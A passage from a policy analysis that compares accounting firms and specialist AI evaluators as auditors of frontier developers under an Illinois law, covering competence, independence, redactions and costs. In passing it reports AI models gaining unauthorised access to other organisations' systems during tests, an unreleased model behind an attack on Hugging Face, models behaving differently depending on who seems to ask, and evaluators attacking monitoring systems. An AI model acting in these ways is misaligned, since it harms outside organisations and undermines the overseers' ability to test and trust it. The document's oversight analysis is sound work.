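- METR comes to the programme with recent experience of OpenAI's monitoring system and of the Hugging Face incident.
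- Goodfire brings methods for examining a model's inner workings, which could help where a model's answers or written reasoning are misleading.

Transluce's assignment is the more useful preparation for an Illinois audit, because it involves judging the quality of one group of the developer's tests. Apollo's findings could show whether OpenAI's account of the risks from internal use is accurate. Neither firm's assignment includes checking whether OpenAI met its deadlines, followed its release procedure or put the right people in charge, although OpenAI's rules for the programme provide for discussions with employees.

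Critics said that OpenAI offered less than it had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had spoken of "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of firms but made the same complaint. He also found it plausible that the programme fulfils OpenAI's promise under the White House accord, as OpenAI claims. If it does, a company can satisfy the accord by hiring evaluators with narrow assignments.

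### The shortage of qualified people

All these assignments use small teams. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a team of that size, they would need 36 people. That is far fewer than a large accounting firm employs, but these people must understand frontier models well enough to challenge their developers. The same few firms also test models before release, investigate incidents and advise governments.

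Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role. He argues that a role without a counterpart among the auditors can't be audited. Krywko reports this view in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* and adds that such experts can earn far more elsewhere, which is a serious handicap for firms that compete with the developers for staff. Chiodo's standard seems too strict for checking whether a company published a report on time. It is more persuasive for judging a test of, say, a model's knowledge of biological viruses, because a team of hacking experts would lack the necessary expertise.

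Money may ease the shortage. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for outside evaluation. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the major audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that there is no system to require and reward its use. Freedman has an interest in this argument because he runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. The NYU Stern Center also expects the Illinois requirement to draw expertise into the field. But it takes years to train someone to judge a biological weapons test, and the first Illinois audits are just over a year away.

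Specialist evaluation firms also have little auditing experience. METR's list of its work up to November 2026 includes reviews, evaluations, investigations and attacks on monitoring systems, but no audit of whether a developer complied with its whole framework. The specialists have rarely had to examine how a company assigns responsibility, keeps records or approves decisions, or to sign a conclusion that a regulator might act on. They could learn much of this from an experienced auditor, which is probably easier than teaching an accountant to evaluate a frontier model.

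Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests that one outside partner had built, and a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Accreditation is meant to catch such faults, so opponents of the Illinois law have a point when they ask who oversees the evaluators. But outside scrutiny also helped. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic's staff found relevant transcripts that their first search had missed, including evidence of the fourth incident.

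Some difficulties would remain even with enough staff. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who appears to be asking. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect a test. According to Krywko, Steinhardt replied that this would not reveal new problems before they happen, and conceded, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." The problem matters most to an Illinois auditor when a developer's safety claim depends on how a model behaves in tests.

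## Accounting and certification firms, and how they compare with the specialists

Accounting and certification firms could do most of the work in an Illinois audit, including tasks the specialists have rarely done. But they would need help to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound, and none of the Big Four appears to have publicly audited a frontier developer's safety framework. Wisor still seems to think the Big Four are the more likely choice. He says in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that it is broadly expected that developers could use them, and mentions the specialists as a further possibility.

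### The Big Four and the technology assessors

Every company in the S&P 500 had a Big Four auditor in 2017, according to Homewood and colleagues. The four firms also check whether large online platforms comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. That work is closer to the Illinois task than a financial audit is.

Technology assessors are smaller and concentrate on computer systems. Schellman describes itself as one of the 50 largest accounting firms in the United States, with a focus on IT compliance and cybersecurity. It has certified Anthropic's AI management system, so it knows how at least one frontier developer is organised.

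Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on five criteria in May 2025. The Big Four and the evaluation firms had nearly opposite strengths:

| Criterion | Big Four | Evaluation firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Low | High |
| Risk management expertise | High | Medium |
| Experience of compliance reviews | High | Low |
| Public reputation | High | High |
| Ability to handle sensitive information | High | Medium |

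These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and some are out of date. METR has since gained some experience of checking a company's claims against confidential records through its work at Anthropic. The Big Four's low rating for AI expertise probably still holds for frontier models, because the AI services they have launched since deal mainly with other risks.

### What stands behind an accountant's signature

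An accountant who signs a careless or dishonest examination report can lose their state licence, and the AICPA can expel them if they are a member.

Other checks apply before anything goes wrong. The firm must have its own system for managing quality, and on riskier engagements a senior colleague outside the team often reviews the work before the report goes out. About every three years, accountants from another firm inspect a sample of the firm's engagements. This peer review covers attestation work as well as financial statements. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's Peer Review Board has given reviewers guidance on finding risks in SOC 2 reports, a common kind of technology report.

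This system is better at catching carelessness than technical error. A peer reviewer can see that an auditor never opened the test logs but, being also an accountant, will probably not notice that a biological weapons test was too easy.

Legal liability is a limited safeguard against careless audits. A developer that lost money through its auditor's negligence could sue, subject to any limits in the contract, but members of the public would find it much harder. The Illinois Public Accounting Act generally shields licensed accountants from negligence claims by non-clients, unless the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. Someone injured by a model after a careless audit would probably struggle to meet that condition.

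The protections also depend on the kind of work the firm agrees to do. The Big Four have large consulting businesses, and a consulting report does not have to follow the attestation standards or go through peer review. A developer could therefore hire Deloitte and get much less protection than people would expect from the firm. To prevent this, the contract should state that the work is an examination under attestation standards.

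Certifiers work under a different system, in which an accreditation body can suspend them and someone outside the audit team must decide whether to grant a management system certificate. That accreditation covers certificates, so it does not extend to an Illinois audit report.

Specialist evaluation firms face less outside oversight. If METR published a careless review, it could lose the trust of readers and developers, which would be serious because it depends on developers for access. But no licensing board could bar it from working, and no outside inspector routinely examines its files.

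### The AI assurance that the traditional firms sell

All four firms have set up teams for responsible AI, and at least three have developed services for checking AI systems:

- PwC sells "Assurance for AI", which is meant to give a business confidence that its AI is "designed, deployed, and operated responsibly". PwC presents it as the first service of its kind on the market.
- KPMG launched AI Assurance services in September 2025. They include assessing the risks of AI models and evaluating systems as they run, according to MYCPE ONE's *KPMG Expands AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Capabilities* (2025).
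- EY has been adapting its existing reports on technology controls and developing attestation services that follow an AI system from development to retirement, the Journal of Accountancy reports. It also has its own framework for auditing clients that use AI.

Professional bodies are encouraging this expansion. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA and described accountants as "uniquely positioned" to close the gap in public trust. Both bodies represent accountants, so the description is partly promotional.

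These firms' services mainly suit companies that build AI into their products or operations. A bank might want to know whether its lending model treats applicants fairly, or a retailer whether its customer service agent reveals other people's orders. An auditor who has done such work knows how to obtain records of an AI system's behaviour and check who is responsible for it. But that experience does not teach the auditor to judge how much a model would help someone trying to make a pathogen more contagious.

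### SOC 2 reports and tests of AI agents

A joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes closer to the mix of skills a frontier audit needs. Desai describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant examines the controls a company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses how well the controls were designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the accountant might check that a sample of employees who left during the year lost access to customer data on time. The AICPA is updating the criteria for these examinations, and KPMG expects the new version to cover AI.

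AIUC-1 adds tests of how an agent behaves. Testers make thousands of attempts, based on real incidents, to get the agent to misbehave, with further tests at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fieldguide, which makes AI software for audit firms, already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Unlike those, its AIUC-1 certificate covers how its agents respond when someone tries to trick them.

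The joint offering is still in a pilot phase. The Journal of Accountancy reports that its full launch is expected in early 2027, about a year before the first Illinois audits. If the offering goes well, accounting firms will have practice in combining technical tests and an examination of controls in one engagement.

It would still leave out much of what Illinois requires. AIUC-1 covers the agents a company offers to customers. A certificate for OpenAI's commercial agents would have revealed little about the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Testing an agent also doesn't show whether its developer published its framework on time or followed its own release procedure.

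AIUC itself accredits the firms that audit against AIUC-1. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. The United States therefore has firms accredited to audit the behaviour of AI agents, but their accreditation comes from the company that owns the standard and also sells insurance for AI agents, not from an independent accreditation body such as ANAB. The accreditation also does not cover compliance with a frontier developer's safety framework, so it does not contradict Kudon's claim.

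### No public audit of a frontier safety framework

None of the Big Four appears to have announced that it has audited a frontier developer's safety framework or been appointed to do so. One of them could still have done a review privately. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised by May 2025 to commission outside reviews of their compliance, and Homewood and colleagues point out that a company may keep such a review secret.

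Accenture, a consulting firm rather than an audit firm, is the large professional firm closest to this work. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Anthropic expects the work to include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Homewood and colleagues had rated consulting firms low on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. The rating for AI expertise looks out of date for Accenture, but its work at Anthropic is too recent to show much about its ability to do compliance reviews.

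The Big Four may also not want the job. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the market could be too small for them and the risk to their reputations too great. Even at several million dollars an audit, the six companies in the White House accord would bring in very little for firms with yearly revenues in the tens of billions. A firm that had signed a favourable report shortly before a catastrophe would have to explain that report to all its other clients.

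However, a firm that audits frontier developers early would have an advantage if other states or Congress copied Illinois. The accord's December deadline for engaging auditors should soon give some indication of the firms' interest.

### One Illinois audit, task by task

A full Illinois audit involves at least eight tasks. Judged by the work that each kind of firm has publicly done or sold, the two groups compare as follows:

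| Task | Accounting or certification firm | Specialist evaluation firm |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the framework and the law into a list of duties to check | Yes, this is routine | Partly. Understands the technical promises but has little practice with legal duties |
| Confirm that the list of models is complete and that documents came out on time | Yes | Probably. METR has done similar checks on agents' records |
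| Interview staff about who approves releases and who can stop them | Yes | Partly. Has mostly interviewed researchers about technical matters |
| Trace a sample of release decisions through minutes, messages and approvals | Yes | Little public record |
| Check the security of model weights | Yes for standard controls, but may need help with the most skilled attackers | Only those that specialise in security |
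| Judge whether a capability test was sound | Not alone | Yes, within its own field |
| Rerun a capability test | Not alone | Yes, with access to the model and enough computing power |
| Decide whether a public statement about risk was misleading | Can trace the statement to its evidence but cannot fully judge that evidence | Can judge the evidence but has little practice in deciding what is material or reasonable |

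Accountants are stronger at the tasks that depend on documents and people. Documents alone are not enough. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, says giving an auditor a million of them is as useless as giving none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko.

Interviewing employees well takes skill. Homewood and colleagues explain that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a model's release. An auditor can interview them privately, make sure they know what they may legally disclose, and compare several accounts of the same decision. Specialists could learn to do this, but accounting and certification firms already do it as part of their regular work.

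Accountants' main weakness is in judging capability tests. Suppose a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards if a model completes half of a set of hacking exercises. The developer reports a score of 20 percent and releases the model without the safeguards. An accountant can confirm that the score matches the logs, that the test came before the release and that the developer tested the right version. A specialist might notice that the model had only ten minutes per exercise and poor software tools, and that it would have scored above 50 percent with more time and better tools. An accountant working alone could miss this and report an accurate score that understates what the model can do.

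A specialist evaluation firm could make the opposite mistake by showing that the test was weak but not finding out whether anyone had warned the person who approved the release. The answer could determine whether the company's public statement about the model was reasonable and made in good faith, and so whether the company broke the law.

In security, accountants and certifiers routinely check who can access sensitive files and how a company responds to intrusions. A firm such as Irregular or a team of experienced attackers would be better placed to judge the harder question of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights.

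James and Chase Malackowski make a similar comparison in the column that Bramwell reposted. They expect the accounting firms to hire technical talent fairly easily but to find it harder to fit that talent into their audit methods. They also say the Act forbids research relationships between an evaluation laboratory and the developer it audits. That overstates the ban, which covers financial interests, and an unpaid research project is not obviously one.

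### How an auditor relies on an outside specialist

Auditors often need expertise that they do not have. When a company promises its workers a pension, for example, the auditor may ask an actuary to check how much the promise will cost. The attestation standards allow the same approach for other subjects. In an AI audit, an accounting firm might engage SecureBio to judge a developer's tests for biological risks. It would go through four steps:

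1. The accountant checks that SecureBio has the right expertise and that no tie to the developer compromises its objectivity.
2. The two firms agree on exactly what SecureBio will determine, such as whether the tests were hard enough to support the developer's claim that its model gives no meaningful help with a weapon.
3. SecureBio does the work and explains its method, data and assumptions.
4. The accountant decides whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, and asks for more work if they are not.

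The accountant then signs the report and remains responsible for the whole conclusion, even if a mistake in it was SecureBio's. A favourable opinion normally does not mention the specialist, so that readers do not think the two share responsibility. The Illinois report, however, must name everyone who worked on the audit, which would let readers see whose expertise the accountant relied on.

The fourth step is much harder for AI than for pensions. Actuaries pass professional exams and use established methods, so an accountant has good reason to trust a competent one and some idea of what a normal answer looks like. For a test of biological risks, the accountant would have to rely on the specialist's publications and earlier work, or pay a second specialist to review part of the test. The lack of a credential matters more here than in the wording of the Illinois Act, because the person choosing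 the expert may be unable to recognise a bad one.

The Act's competence test allows this kind of arrangement, but a large accounting firm that has never worked with experts in frontier model safety would need to work with some before it could qualify. An engagement under the White House accord in 2027 would be a natural opportunity to do so.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 would require an auditor to employ or contract with experts in both corporate compliance and the safety of foundation models, according to *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo. Illinois specifically requires experience only with safety. The memo also recommends a team with both kinds of expertise.

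### Joint teams and who answers for the result

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for firms to work together, and the choice affects who is responsible if the audit is wrong.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires one firm, which hires the other as a subcontractor. The lead firm signs the audit's conclusion and is accountable to the developer for the whole audit. It can make a claim against its subcontractor if their contract allows it. The Big Four routinely engage experts in this way. An evaluation firm could also lead and hire experienced auditors, but it has little practice in reaching the kind of conclusion it would be signing.

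Two firms could instead form a consortium. The Act requires a lead auditor to certify the results, so the firms cannot just publish two opinions. Their contract has to specify who decides if they disagree about whether the developer substantially complied.

Third, the developer could hire each firm separately, which is the riskiest option for an Illinois audit. The accounting firm might assume that the evaluator is responsible for the quality of the tests, while the evaluator answers only the narrow question in its contract. Both could do their jobs properly without anyone deciding whether the tests supported the developer's public statements. Homewood and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility can blur accountability, and that employees may not know which firm is responsible for what.

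A joint team led by one firm can largely solve the problem of missing skills. It also makes better use of scarce specialists, who can spend their time on tests while accountants check dates and approvals. But it can't supply the agreed criteria that the field lacks, such as how hard a hacking test should be.

Readers may also trust a report because of the firm's reputation, even if little technical work went into it. Suppose a Big Four firm puts 20 people on an audit and hires two outside experts for one week to review all the capability tests. The report's most important judgement would then rest on a week's work by two people. The firm could guard against this by publishing the number of days each expert worked, the tests they examined, the access they had and any disagreement with the lead auditor, though Illinois does not require this level of detail.

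### What different reviews would cost

Homewood and colleagues suggest three depths of review but do not put prices on them:

- The minimal version uses a Big Four firm alone. It relies on high-level sources such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements.
- A more ambitious version adds an evaluation firm, internal procedures and interviews with staff.
- The most comprehensive version pairs a Big Four firm with experts in particular risks. They can also examine system logs, test results and the models themselves.

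A Big Four firm has a role in all three versions, even though METR staff helped write the paper. The minimal version would be a poor basis for an Illinois audit, because an organisation chart cannot show whether staff followed a release procedure. The second version could support many of the conclusions the Act requires, but the auditor would still need the test results themselves to judge some of the developer's claims about risk.

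A review takes up the developer's staff time as well as its money. Senior managers have to negotiate the terms, staff have to give interviews, and lawyers may have to supervise the release of confidential documents. Some of this work takes about as long for a small review as for a large one, so it is a greater burden on smaller companies. Hiring a second firm adds another contract and more people who could leak sensitive information. The developer can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by doing an internal review first to fix obvious problems.

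If Brundage and colleagues are right that a moderately deep audit would cost $1 million or more, it would cost at least as much as the maximum penalty for a first failure to have one. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford either. Reputation and the higher penalties for later violations are therefore probably stronger incentives than the first fine for a developer to pay for a serious audit.

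### Other possible auditors

Government institutes have some advantages over private firms. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain test advanced models, and governments hold classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators may lack. But neither institute sells compliance audits, and Illinois cannot order a federal or foreign body to provide them. An Illinois auditor could more realistically use an institute's test results as evidence, if the institute and the developer agreed to share them.

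Government contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton have many employees with security clearances and long experience of defence and intelligence work. They could help check the security of model weights or run tests that involve classified information. But clearances and defence contracts do not show that a firm can judge a developer's internal controls, so Booz Allen would have to demonstrate its competence like any other auditor. It does not appear to have audited a frontier safety framework either.

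Rival developers understand frontier models better than almost anyone. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they ran on each other's models, so such cooperation is possible. But rivals would be hard to trust as auditors. A company could gain from an unfavourable report on a competitor, or it might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment, and few developers would show a rival their unreleased models. Some also have investments that would disqualify them. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic.

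Many law firms have relevant experience because they conduct internal investigations and are skilled at interviewing. Homewood and colleagues consider legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer's findings confidential, an advantage for a voluntary review. In Illinois it could be a drawback, because the developer has to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Security auditors such as NCC Group could check the protection of model weights, and firms such as BABL AI can turn a vague AI policy into steps that an auditor can check. All of these firms would probably work better as part of a team than as the only auditor.

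### Whether developers can find auditors of proven competence

A firm can show competence through its past work as well as through accreditation, and for most of the eight tasks at least one kind of firm already has a relevant record. The last task, deciding whether a statement was misleading, needs both kinds of firm, which can form a joint team. The opponents' third premise, that developers cannot hire anyone of proven competence without accreditation or recognised standards, is therefore wrong. So is NetChoice's claim that developers would have to hire auditors who do not exist.

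But no firm or team has publicly carried out the whole audit. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, told WIRED that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". That fairly describes the market in 2026. However, the Act requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence to perform the audit, not to have performed one already, which would prevent anyone from lawfully doing the first.

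The strongest form of the premise is CTA's more modest claim that the market does not yet have enough qualified auditors. The Big Four have enough accountants for every large frontier developer, but good joint teams also depend on a few dozen specialists, many of whom are already busy inside those developers. If several developers want the same biosecurity experts in early 2028, some may have to wait or accept less experienced ones. They can wait because the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

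A trial audit in 2027 would be better evidence than anything either side has offered. One developer could hire an accounting firm and an evaluation firm to examine its compliance with Section 10, then publish the report along with how long the audit took, what access the auditors had and which duties they could not check.

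## Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

Even a competent, accredited firm can be too dependent on a frontier developer for anyone to trust its audit of that developer. An accreditation scheme would therefore solve only part of the problem that the opponents raised in Illinois. Some specialist firms take no money from developers, but their staff often have close personal ties to developers' employees. The large accounting firms, which have detailed rules about such ties, also sell technology companies many services besides audits.

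### Five conditions of independence

Independence consists of several conditions, and a firm can meet some of them while failing others:

- The auditor has no financial interest in the client. Owning shares is the plainest breach. An auditor that earns half its income from one developer has an interest too, because it can't afford to lose the contract.
- The auditor does not review its own advice. A firm that designed a developer's system for monitoring AI agents will be reluctant to report that the system misses attacks.
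- The client does not control the scope. A developer that can exclude its unreleased models from the audit may get a clean report while its riskiest models go unexamined.
- The auditor is free to publish its findings, and to tell readers when the client has withheld something.
- The auditor's staff keep some distance from the client's staff. Marriage, friendship and the hope of a job can all make criticism harder.

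In Desai's example, a developer hires a firm for a narrow assignment and receives a favourable report, which the developer's customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. This could happen even if every test in the report were accurate.

Accreditation covers some of these conditions. The general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars them from certifying a management system they recently helped to set up. But the client chooses the certifier, pays it, and decides which parts of its business to put forward for certification. Licences have not guaranteed independence either. In 2000, Arthur Andersen, a licensed firm and one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

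The Illinois Act bans financial interests and makes the auditor disclose other conflicts. Section 10 also fixes what the auditor must examine, so the developer cannot negotiate a narrower scope. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have no such protection, because their arrangements are voluntary.

### How the specialists pay their way

METR has the strictest funding policy of the specialist firms. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it says it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free access to developers' models. When METR uses that access to assess the company providing it, the access is more a requirement of the work than a payment. But METR also uses it for general research and engineering, which makes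 it a subsidy that a developer could withdraw.

Other evaluators accept payment. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI's policy is to pay outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and never to make the payment depend on the result. This rules out bonuses for favourable results, which the Illinois Act also forbids, but evaluators still want to be hired again.

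Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the owners of any small evaluation firm might hope to sell it to a developer, which would give them a reason to avoid harsh reports. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

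Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to give it access.

METR has acknowledged that its reliance on strong relationships with companies influenced its assessment of four developers in early 2026, both in the design of the exercise and in smaller decisions. Any of the developers could withdraw silently before approving the release of its confidential information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve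 the public report. But even though METR takes no money from the companies, it softened minor parts of the report to protect its access to them.

An Illinois auditor should feel less of this pressure during the audit, because the Act entitles it to the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor faces the pressure again when the year ends and the developer decides whom to hire next.

### Family, friends and former colleagues

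In September 2026, METR's personal ties became a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the top AI companies. A lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

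A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, the investigator's husband was not helping to oversee the company while she examined it. But METR is now assessing OpenAI's models and monitoring, and the simplest precaution would be to keep anyone with a spouse on the foundation's board off that work.

Critics also pointed to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe. An evaluator who believes that AI could end humanity may be too severe, rather than too lenient as one with friends at a developer might be. But evaluators could also be lenient towards a company whose leaders share their views, which is roughly what critics suspect of METR and Anthropic.

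*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

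That conclusion is too strong as a judgement on METR's record. METR has published that one of Anthropic's risk arguments did not support its conclusion, and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold earlier than the company thought. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish either finding. But a reader cannot see criticisms left out of a report because of friendship. This is largely why accountants' rules forbid certain relationships without requiring proof that a relationship changed the result.

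AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, so strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, whichever way they move. If someone who had just left Anthropic's biosecurity team had to wait two years before auditing Anthropic, the rule would prevent an obvious conflict but also exclude one of the few people able to judge Anthropic's biosecurity tests. She could audit Google in the meantime, though Anthropic might fairly object if she took its secrets with her. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessments.

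Auditors who work inside a developer's offices get even closer to its staff. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

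The case for embedding evaluators is that outsiders who see only a finished model miss what happens during its development, as Apollo Research argues from the Hugging Face attack. That seems right, so it makes sense to keep evaluators' access but limit how familiar they become with the developer. An evaluation firm could, for example, rotate its staff and have colleagues who have never worked in the developer's offices review the conclusions. Dario Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but bank supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses.

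### What the traditional firms also sell

Accounting firms have much more formal protection against conflicts of interest. US law bars the auditor of a listed company's accounts from selling that company many kinds of consulting, requires the lead partner to hand over after five years, and makes members of the audit team wait a year before taking senior financial posts at the client. These rules apply to financial audits, but the AICPA's code of conduct also requires independence for examinations under attestation standards.

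The firms have larger commercial ties to developers than the specialists do. PwC announced in May 2024 that it would become the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies, and the product's biggest customer. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its roughly 470,000 employees. Being a customer is not much of a conflict by itself, since every accounting firm uses software from companies that it or its competitors audit. Reselling is more serious, because a reseller would lose income if a damning audit report drove customers away from OpenAI. That stake could well count as a financial interest under the Illinois Act.

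An auditor that also does consulting could end up reviewing its own work. A Big Four firm might help a developer write its safety framework and design the controls for it in 2027, then offer to audit both in 2028. The Act does not expressly prevent this. Accenture, which leads one of the embedded evaluations at Anthropic, also has a large business helping companies adopt Claude. It may evaluate Anthropic's safeguards well, but its consulting business would benefit from customers thinking that Claude is safe.

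Even proper auditing work can put a firm in an awkward position. Schellman certified Anthropic's AI management system. If it also did Anthropic's Illinois audit and found that the company's controls had failed, readers might ask why it had not noticed earlier. EY has long audited the accounts of Google's parent company and Meta. For a firm that already audits a developer's accounts, the Illinois audit would be a small addition to a much more valuable relationship.

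A developer therefore chooses between two groups with different weaknesses, and a joint team would not cancel them out. If METR supplied the technical experts and a reseller of the developer's products signed the report, METR's policy of refusing payment would not remove the reseller's conflict of interest.

### What developers can remove from a report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators some freedom to publish. The terms that the evaluators themselves have described differ in ways that matter:

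| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may have redacted | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator discuss the redactions? | Yes, including whether its findings depended on them | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
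| Other limits | Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret | No information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results from models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Amodei has said the company may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo has the same protection at OpenAI. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish than METR.

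The companies have good reasons for keeping some control. Anthropic argues that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other parts, such as details of its computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually give software companies this time, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers.

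Without any redactions, a report on biological risks could become a guide for the people it was meant to stop. Chiodo is therefore too strict in thinking that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and the word "proprietary" permits redactions made for those reasons, since it covers nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a developer.

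Under the terms of its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact evidence and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence supports.

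The same project also showed the value of outside access. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but without METR's access nobody outside the company would have known how close the estimate was to two.

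The most worrying restriction is that Transluce's terms at OpenAI let it publish results only about released models, although it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found behaviour like the Hugging Face attack in such a model during its pilot, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings.

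OpenAI's limit on what employees tell Apollo is easier to defend. An offhand remark by one engineer may be wrong, and financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo considers the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the agreement.

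A developer can also influence a report by deciding what the evaluator examines. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, though it can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns of this risk, arguing that badly constructed assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

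In Illinois, the developer cannot narrow the audit in this way, but it controls the redactions and must describe and justify them. The Act gives the auditor no express right to tell the public that a redaction removed the basis for a conclusion. Auditors could ask for that right in their contracts, as METR, Apollo and Transluce have done. It would be better to put the right in the law and let the attorney general or a judge settle disputed redactions.

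### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required many polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. The state's pollution regulator had to approve the auditors, and their teams had to include people with relevant scientific qualifications, so they had official recognition that AI auditors lack. But each factory chose its own auditor, agreed a price and paid it.

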